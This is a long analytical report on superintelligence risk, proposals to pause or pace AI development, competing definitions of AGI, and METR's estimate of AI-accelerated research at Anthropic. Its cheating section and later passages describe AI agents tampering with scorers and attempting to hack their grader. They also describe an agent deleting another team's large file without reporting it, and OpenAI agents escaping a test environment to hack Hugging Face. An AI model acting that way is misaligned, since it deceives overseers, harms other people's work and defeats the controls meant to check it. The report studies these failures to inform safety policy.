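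Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, inspect its workings and hold it back when something looks wrong, and he thinks the right choices can make it "very small". He has also argued that the pessimists tacitly assume an AI system would pursue one narrow goal single-mindedly. A commenter in the online discussion *On the adolescence of technology* answers that this is a conclusion they have argued for at length. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work will be enough. The complaint seems fair about superintelligence, since Amodei's examples of good practice all come from systems that people can still check.

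### Evidence from cheating

Current models give the first premise some support. Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that agents attempt each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

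The Ukrainian article *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Even the lowest rate matters when agents do a lot of work. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs, though the rate could be lower in everyday work that offers fewer opportunities to cheat.

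Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 computer-security tasks under three sets of instructions. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but honestly solved only 26.1%. The other passes came from cheating, such as finding published solutions online. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated, and in four cases a warning made cheating more common.

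These results bear on superintelligence because they show that developers can't yet get fully reliable behaviour even on tasks where people can check the answer. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the worry that the same habit could do more harm where more is at stake. In an Anthropic study from August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But cheating rates differ nearly eightyfold between models, and range from 8.0% to 62.8% among Google's alone, which suggests that developers have a good deal of influence over the problem.

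Taking a shortcut on a programming task is also very different from planning to take power, and Gray Swan can count only the cheating it detects. If a superhuman system scored 0%, people would struggle to tell whether it was honest or good at hiding its cheating. The tests therefore support the first premise for today's models, but they do not settle whether the problem will get harder or easier.

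In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents behaved more as pessimists fear. While taking a computer-security test, they broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. The agents behaved rather single-mindedly, which weakens his own objection to the pessimists.

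### A failure that can't be undone

The second premise is that engineers, who usually learn from failures, might not get the chance to do so with a superintelligence. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. A system with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to stop people from correcting it or switching it off, and a superhuman one might succeed.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises Irving's view that an AI system would need four skills to kill everyone: hacking into other computers, persuading people to act for it, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. Companies already train models for closely related abilities. Irving also points out that a developer whose new model is too weak can try again, but a bad enough failure of control may leave nobody to try again. Even small risks add up. If each new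 generation of AI had a 2% chance of causing such a failure, the chance of at least one over 20 generations would be about 33%.

Optimists reply that weaker systems will fail first, as OpenAI's agents did, and that developers can fix the cause before failures become more dangerous. Amodei adds that well-made AI will be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. People can learn from an early failure if each round of progress takes years, but in an intelligence explosion they might have only months. The defence also works only if people can trust the AI defending them, which is the issue raised by the first premise.

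### Whether people can hold back

Supporters of the third premise argue that dangerous AI needs vast numbers of specialised chips, that only a handful of companies make them, and that few people would have to agree. Irving thinks agreement among fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could slow development substantially. In *The AI Ban We Need* (2025), the campaigner Andrea Miotti compares a ban on superintelligence to the international action that halted the growth of the ozone hole. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer with others that did the same job, but nobody has yet shown that safer kinds of AI could do everything a superintelligence would.

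Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He cites AI's benefits, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that people can build it safely.

Others fear that a pause would never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, Wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a wave of investment that would be hard to restart, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) compares this worry to that of someone on fire who refuses water for fear of never being warm again, and argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is so valuable. AI funding collapsed twice in the twentieth century and returned both times, which supports Grace's view, though recovery took years.

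Even a temporary pause has a downside. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks that stopping and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. Irving accepts that better models would do more, but expects years of growth from existing ones because people have barely learned to use them.

The time gained by stopping or slowing AI development helps only if people use it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats restraint as one of three things that make AI development safer, along with progress in safety methods and the ability to judge how dangerous a system is. Proposals for restraint differ in what they would stop and in what would have to improve before development resumed.

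### Banning superintelligence

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

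A ban needs a list like this because a law that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late. But a list broad enough to catch superintelligence early may also catch useful products, and the libertarian magazine Reason objects that this one would cover AI already in use. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would not affect existing products, but lawmakers would have to decide how much help from AI counts as recursive self-improvement, since AI companies already use models to write code and filter data.

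Some researchers think only a halt would be enough. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, says that merely slowing down won't avert disaster (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'*).

### Aguirre's test and limits

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would allow very powerful AI as long as it lacks a certain combination of properties. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, scores a system on three:

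- autonomy, or how far it acts without people;
- generality, or how many kinds of task it can do and adapt to;
- intelligence, or how well it does them.

Aguirre thinks the danger lies in systems that match or exceed the best humans in intelligence, generality and autonomy, because they could replace people entirely and escape their control. He calls systems without that combination *Tool AI*. AlphaFold, for example, scores high only on intelligence, while a self-driving car is autonomous but does one job. He expects Tool AI to deliver most of what people want from AI, including better medicine and faster science.

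He proposes four measures. Developers would have to report the computation they use, and governments would cap it. Developers of systems high on all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Regulators would demand more proof of safety for riskier systems. Amodei prefers a milder liability rule, under which companies pay only when they fail to take reasonable care.

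Aguirre's example cap is 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. The running limit is about the peak output of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. GPT-4's training in 2022 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the largest training runs have grown fourfold a year since then, they reached the training limit in just under three years, so the cap would probably restrict the leading companies now.

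Agents have moved closer to the dangerous combination since Aguirre wrote. Claude Fable 5.2 can work alone for 30 hours, and its work passes on 41.3% of varied freelance projects, though it still falls short of the best humans on many of them. Customers can also turn a tool into an agent by adding ordinary software, so a rule about autonomy has to cover what customers build as well as what the developer sells.

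### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants to build AI that understands the world without acting in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes a design called Scientist AI. A world model would generate theories that might explain the available data, and a second program would use those theories to estimate how likely different answers to a question are. Scientist AI would treat what people write as evidence to explain, whereas today's models learn to imitate people and produce answers that graders rate highly. It could therefore record that someone made a claim without accepting the claim as true.

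Researchers could use such a system to suggest hypotheses or as a guardrail for agents. Suppose an agent tries to delete a large file from a shared store. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that another team needs the file, and ordinary software would block the deletion if the probability exceeded a set limit. Such a guardrail might have stopped the agent in Gray Swan's test.

The system the paper describes is still a research plan. Its guardrail would be only as reliable as its probability estimates, and it would need a usable definition of harm. A careless owner could also ask the system which action would best achieve some aim, then take that action. Bengio's design removes the danger of an AI system with its own aims, but not the danger of people misusing it. The system would also have to compete with AI agents, or governments would have to restrict those agents.

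### Pacing the frontier

*Pacing* means slowing AI progress without stopping it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible.

Amodei took up the idea in September. He thought the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023 made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can see how AI goes wrong in current models. The Hugging Face attack also alarmed him, as did how much AI had sped up its own development since the summer.

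His plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, as supervisors do at some banks. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments. The US and its allies would then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

The second essay, from November, proposes a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk. The law would also set a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait of its own. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident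 prompted the delay, according to the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

Critics object to the idea of blocking only models that fail a safety review. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. No one knows, even in theory, how to prove that a dangerously capable model is safe, so companies under pressure might win approval with weak arguments. IFP, a think tank in Washington, suggests a rule that takes effect only if automated AI research passes a set threshold. The rule would then give companies incentives to move resources from risky research to safety work or new uses of existing AI.

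### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, has estimated the effects of several measures. Most of its figures come from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The last row is a rough estimate from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
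|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on computation for improving AI | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year |

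Anthropic's delay has so little effect because the company's staff can keep improving algorithms and running smaller experiments, which will benefit the model they train in January. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. A waiting period has a larger effect because it slows the loop in which each model helps build the next.

These figures are uncertain medians from a model whose authors want a stronger slowdown, so the ranking of the measures is more trustworthy than the exact delays. The figures also measure only the time gained. The six-week delay may have been worthwhile if it made the weights harder to steal, regardless of its effect on when dangerous AI arrives.

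The cap would directly limit research to make AI more capable. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company that uses 64% of its computation for this research would have to cut that share to 15% and use the rest to serve customers or study safety. If progress depends on computation as strongly as the researchers Forethought cites expected, this cut would slow human scientists' research by about 27%. Automated researchers also need computation to run, so the effect would grow as they took over more of the work.

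### Checking limits and keeping them

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need huge data centres and a lot of electricity. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, companies would regularly disclose what they use their computation for, and independent auditors would check these disclosures. Aguirre would also build limits into the chips. That could work for new chips, but inspectors would have to find the millions already sold, and a developer can spread training over many sites. Checking what a chip is doing is harder than counting chips, since the same hardware can serve customers or train a new model.

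Better algorithms make any fixed limit on training computation weaker every year. If they cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, regulators would have to lower a limit of 10²⁷ operations to 3.7 × 10²⁵ after three years to keep AI from becoming more capable. After ten years the limit would be 1.7 × 10²², less than a tenth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Sixteen H100 chips running at 40% of their peak could do that much in about a month, and inspectors can't find every room with sixteen chips the way they can find a giant data centre.

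MIRI's 2025 draft treaty would restrict some research into algorithms as well as large training runs, though ideas are much harder to police than chips. Limits on computation would slow this research somewhat, because researchers find better algorithms partly through large experiments. But such limits are probably better suited to delaying superintelligence by several years than to preventing it for good.

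Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how many years people need to reduce the risk. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the US could not pause alone for longer than that without risking its lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an agreement with China. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume slowly only if talks fail. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group's larger plan would delay superintelligence until 2040.

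Lifland and colleagues also expect that if the US slows down, Chinese companies that copy American work will slow down too, so the US might lose less of its lead by pausing. That effect would shrink if Chinese developers relied more on their own research.

The two governments took a small step towards cooperation in September 2026 by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. The hotline could help them respond to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but neither country has agreed to limit its training runs or let the other inspect its data centres.

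## The objection that the goal is too vague

Laws against superintelligence, forecasts of its arrival and companies' promises to build it all need a definition of it. Some critics think nobody can define it well enough, and object that "human-level AI", "transformative AI" and "the singularity" are too unclear to serve as research goals or as events to forecast.

The terms can be unclear about ability, date, mechanism or social effect. Ability causes the most dispute, because people disagree about which tasks count and which humans AI has to match. Unclear abilities also make for unclear dates. Altman said in 2024 that he no longer saw AGI as "a moment in time" and that people would probably not agree even on the year it arrived, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

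The term "singularity" leaves the mechanism unclear, since writers disagree about what counts as self-improvement and how fast it has to be. "Transformative AI" specifies only an effect on society, which people can confirm only after it has happened. Even a very capable AI system might not have this effect. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that a general technology changes society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to complementary inventions.

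### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most exact definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and express it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π (pi) is the agent and μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game, that sends it observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The agent's score, Υ (upsilon), is a weighted sum of V over every environment that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit in K halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 30-bit description has a weight of about a billionth.

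The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Intelligence tests use it too. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions but doesn't accept Occam's razor as the basis for the weights.

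IBM's chess computer Deep Blue plays superbly, but chess is a single environment with a fairly long description, so playing it well adds little to the score. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue ranks below a trivial program that records which actions brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. That seems right for a measure of general intelligence, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

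Nobody can calculate the score exactly, though. Finding K(μ) requires checking whether any shorter program describes the same environment. Some programs never stop running, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the formula "is not straightforward".

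The score also depends on the *reference machine*, the computer that runs the descriptions. Switching machines changes the length of a description by at most a fixed amount, the size of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. But if that program takes 20 bits, the switch can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of reference machine matters. Suppose a reference machine gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where one opening move brings full reward forever and the other brings none. Agents that open with the right move score above 0.999 and the rest score below 0.001, however clever they are. For any behaviour a program can produce, even doing nothing, some reference machine makes it almost the most intelligent possible. Leike and Hutter call the machines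 in their proofs unnatural, but no one has found a principled way to choose a natural one.

Genewein and colleagues use the formula as an argument that intelligence lies on a continuum, not as a literal measure. This lets them discuss AGI and superintelligence without exact thresholds. That is reasonable for a study of technical routes, but a law or contract has to specify which systems it covers.

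### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single threshold with a scale. "Emerging" systems match an unskilled person or do somewhat better. "Competent" systems reach the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, "Expert" systems the 90th and "Exceptional" systems the 99th, while "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. A general system has to reach its level on most cognitive tasks, but it doesn't have to perform physical tasks or be deployed.

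It is unclear which people AI should be compared with. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as matching the median person and equate it with "Competent AGI". But a system that knows no Finnish matches the median person at translating Finnish and falls far short of the median Finnish translator. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris and Legg co-wrote both papers.

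Counting tasks is a bigger problem. Suppose a system performs at the 99th percentile on 60 of 100 tasks and fails the other 40 completely. If "most" tasks means more than half, it counts as Exceptional AGI. If someone then splits ten of the failed tasks into four narrower ones each, the list grows to 130 tasks and the system succeeds on only 46% of them, so it loses its rating without having changed. Morris and colleagues accept that clear ratings will require a standard set of tasks. Burnell and colleagues report that existing tests cover learning, attention and social understanding poorly.

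Testers also have to decide whether a model's tools count as part of the system. A model usually scores higher with good tools, but Burnell and colleagues compare treating that gain as greater intelligence in the model to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme treats every system as either narrow or general, and they would grade generality on five levels as well.

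### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous AI that does most "economically valuable work" better than people. Morris and colleagues place this definition nearer to their Exceptional level than to Competent. They like its focus on what systems can do, but object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear market value. A system might also be able to do valuable work that the law doesn't let it do.

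Measuring work by its price causes another difficulty, because AI changes prices. Suppose customers pay $100 billion a year for some body of work, and AI learns to do tasks worth $60 billion of it better than people. By value, AI now outperforms people at most of the work. Competition then cuts the price of those tasks by 90%, to $6 billion, while the remaining human work still costs $40 billion. If the amount of work stays the same, AI's share by value falls to 13%, and the system no longer meets the threshold even though it is as capable as before. Using the prices of a fixed year would solve this, but the charter's definition doesn't specify one.

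OpenAI also agreed to a very different threshold with Microsoft. Fletcher and Khan describe leaked documents under which OpenAI could declare AGI only after generating $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

### Ten abilities and a score of 57%

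*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers had debated general intelligence largely without using the research on testing it in people. Hendrycks and colleagues start from that research and define an AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. They score systems on ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on a century of statistical work on mental tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

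| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades different kinds of AGI definition, rates this kind highly for breadth. The abilities come from an existing theory, so nobody can quietly drop the ones that a favoured system lacks. But the definition doesn't specify whether a system has to use its abilities without being prompted.

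The total can mislead because a system could score 90% with no ability to store memories. Hendrycks and colleagues say this "amnesia" would severely limit the system, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. Reynolds (*From Checklists to Clusters*, 2025) objects to weighting the scores equally, which lets a system earn nine points for speed while retaining nothing from one session to the next.

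Many people would score below 100% under this definition. A deaf professor would lose most of the points for hearing and speech. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a full score represents someone highly proficient in every area tested, which many graduates are not. So a score below 100% can't rule out human-level ability, though a full score may be good evidence of it.

### One system, several verdicts

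Whether GPT-4 counts as AGI depends on the definition. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that models like it were already AGI because they could handle so many topics, tasks and languages. Elon Musk claimed in a lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 was a form of AGI.

| Definition | What AGI requires | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Broad generality | Passes |
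| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | The median skilled adult's level on most cognitive tasks | Fails; "Emerging" |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most valuable work | Fails |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten abilities | Fails; 27% |
| Legg and Hutter | No threshold | No computable score |

More capable systems could also meet one definition but not another. A system that did most paid work better than people, but relied on written notes because it couldn't form lasting memories, would meet OpenAI's definition but score at most 90% on the ten abilities. A system with the mental abilities of a very bright school-leaver could score 100% and still be unable to work as a lawyer or an accountant.

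### The case against AGI as a guiding goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, doubt that better definitions would go far enough. They argue that pursuing AGI makes six existing problems worse:

- *Illusion of consensus*: people use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- *Supercharging bad science*: researchers make claims too vague to refute, for instance that a model has "imagination".
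- *Presuming value-neutrality*: researchers treat the choice of which abilities matter as purely technical, when it is partly ethical and political.
- *Goal lottery*: money, prestige or luck decides what the field pursues, as when researchers chase top scores on popular benchmarks.
- *Generality debt*: developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- *Normalised exclusion*: experts in other fields, and the communities AI affects, have little say in its goals.

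They recommend pursuing many specific goals instead of one, and having a wider range of people choose them. Computing power now devoted to AGI could then support more varied research.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the reply that researchers should simply define AGI better. They concede that Morris's team avoids some of the traps by separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks. But many people want AGI as a goal because it gives the field a single vision, which conflicts with having many goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also expect the words "intelligence" and "general" to attract hype however carefully researchers define them.

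The argument is convincing against claims that use a vague word in place of evidence. But researchers on narrow AI also chase benchmarks and leave out the people affected, and the paper doesn't measure how much worse the goal of AGI makes these problems, so its claim that AGI is the main cause is less convincing. The one unifying goal Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would accept, supporting and benefiting human beings, is at least as vague as AGI. They can answer that there are established ways to check whether a product meets people's needs.

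### Testing a system with no stated purpose

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a related argument in 2024, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues summarise. Engineers test a product under its standard operating conditions, such as a bridge's maximum load, or a drug's dose and the disease it treats. They argue that a system meant to learn and act in any environment has no standard conditions, so nobody can test it properly.

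Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that its system fails less than 1% of the time. For one stated use, 299 random trials without a failure are enough, because a system that failed 1% of the time would pass all of them only about 5% of the time. For 10,000 separate uses, the company would need about three million trials, and customers would still think of uses it had not tested.

A better reply to the objection is that people can test each use of a general AI system before they rely on it. Burnell and colleagues consider such tests essential and say that general measures of ability can't replace them. The comparison with processors, which companies sell without knowing what customers will run on them, is weaker because a processor has an exact specification for each operation and a general AI system doesn't.

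This works for a hospital that wants AI to read one kind of scan. It works less well for agents that choose their own methods, like those that left OpenAI's computer-security test and attacked Hugging Face. Gebru and Torres's argument is a good reason to limit what general systems may do unsupervised, though it doesn't show that such systems are impossible or useless.

### Whose interests the language serves

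In December 2025, James O'Sullivan argued in the magazine Noema that the language of superintelligence serves the interests of the people building it. Fletcher and Khan similarly call companies' definitions of AGI "political instruments" that draw attention to certain abilities, make existing business models look legitimate and influence what proof investors and regulators demand.

The Microsoft agreement is Fletcher and Khan's best evidence, because money depended on the term "AGI". The terms tied to Microsoft's investment gave it no benefit from any AGI OpenAI built. The date of the declaration therefore mattered to both companies, even if the technology didn't change that day. Fletcher and Khan suspect that such a threshold rewards delay and ambiguity.

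Self-interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Self-interest also can't explain all the talk of superintelligence, since Yudkowsky and Irving use the same language to demand that companies stop. A critic might answer that even warnings advertise the product's power. Specific claims are easier to judge. Outsiders can test whether a model can break into a computer, but not whether AGI is "close" until someone says what would count as AGI.

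### Working without a definition

Vague concepts can still guide research. Doctors pursue health and biologists study species without definitions that everyone accepts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves say that disagreement about privacy can be useful, because it lets the concept adapt as society changes. But doctors turn "health" into specific targets, such as lower blood pressure. The comparison supports AGI as a goal only if AI researchers do the same, and the lists of levels and abilities are attempts to do so.

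Forecasters can avoid having to define AGI by predicting something measurable. In October 2025 the best AI agent passed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Suppose one forecaster had then given a 20% chance that an agent would pass 40% by the end of 2026, and another had given a 70% chance. Claude Fable 5.2 has since passed 41.3%. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. The first forecaster scores 0.64 and the second scores 0.09.

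Some broad forecasts are still clearly wrong, such as Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would soon do all human work, which failed on any reasonable reading. The vagueness of the goal matters most when systems are close to reaching it, as the best models now are by some definitions.

AI can also become dangerous before people agree on a definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including systems that can create a pandemic pathogen, attack a country's power grid or carry out all AI research without people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed to be good at hacking, but they didn't need to match a well-educated adult at judging music.

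### Replacing the word with a list of abilities

Some arguments for building superhuman AI hold up well when the term "superhuman AI" is replaced with a list of specific abilities. Amodei's medical argument does, because he names the abilities he has in mind, such as choosing experiments and inventing methods. It supports building AI with those abilities but is not a reason to add others, such as hacking. The argument from competition also holds for abilities with military uses, although a lead in one may not bring a lead in the rest.

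The objection only partly undermines Bostrom's calculation, which depends on AI that can keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If that ability arrived separately from the dangerous ones, there would be no single launch date to choose. The objection is a stronger challenge to the claim that AGI is inevitable. Market demand may make cheap AI programmers almost certain, but that doesn't guarantee a system that can do everything.

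Much of the case for restraint doesn't depend on general terms like "AGI." Irving's fear of losing control rests on specific skills such as hacking and persuasion. The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on whether AI can automate AI research and how much that research yields. A ban on "superintelligence" does need a list of specific traits, like the "precursor" traits in the Sanders and Casar bill. The objection is strongest against a plan to act only once AGI arrives, because different definitions would trigger the plan at different times and some dangerous abilities could appear before AGI.

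A list of abilities includes only those that someone thought of. François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A system that learns quickly could pass every safety test and then pick up a dangerous skill. So the list must also include the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks, which is much of what people mean by "general".

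## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

An intelligence explosion requires AI that can do AI research, and research gains that outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Until 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess whether either condition was met, because the evidence was inside a few companies. Since then, METR has studied one of those companies from within, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures about their own research.

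### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work.

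In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index relies on *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, a model's chance of passing a test item is

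1/(1 + e^−(a − d))

where a is the model's ability and d is the item's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model passes half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it passes 73% of the time, and at two units higher, 88%. Fitting the formula to all the results at once places every model and benchmark on the same scale, even though no model has taken every test. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

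Analysts measure acceleration by plotting the scores over time, fitting a line with one bend, and dividing the slope after the bend by the slope before it. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic made nearly two years of its earlier progress in one year.

Other reasonable ways of doing METR's analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, which would make its later acceleration look too large, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Steady progress on the index means that a model's odds of passing a given item grow by the same factor each year. The index's units are arbitrary, so "twice as fast" on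 this scale need not mean twice as fast on another.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. Unreleased internal models don't fit that pattern, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Readers can't check the rest of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions therefore hide possible reasons to doubt METR's conclusion as well as support for it.

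Anthropic's earlier risk report, from August, shows how much redaction can matter. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a substantial speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold and it considered a true figure above twofold plausible. METR used one indicator in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times.

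The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

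### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

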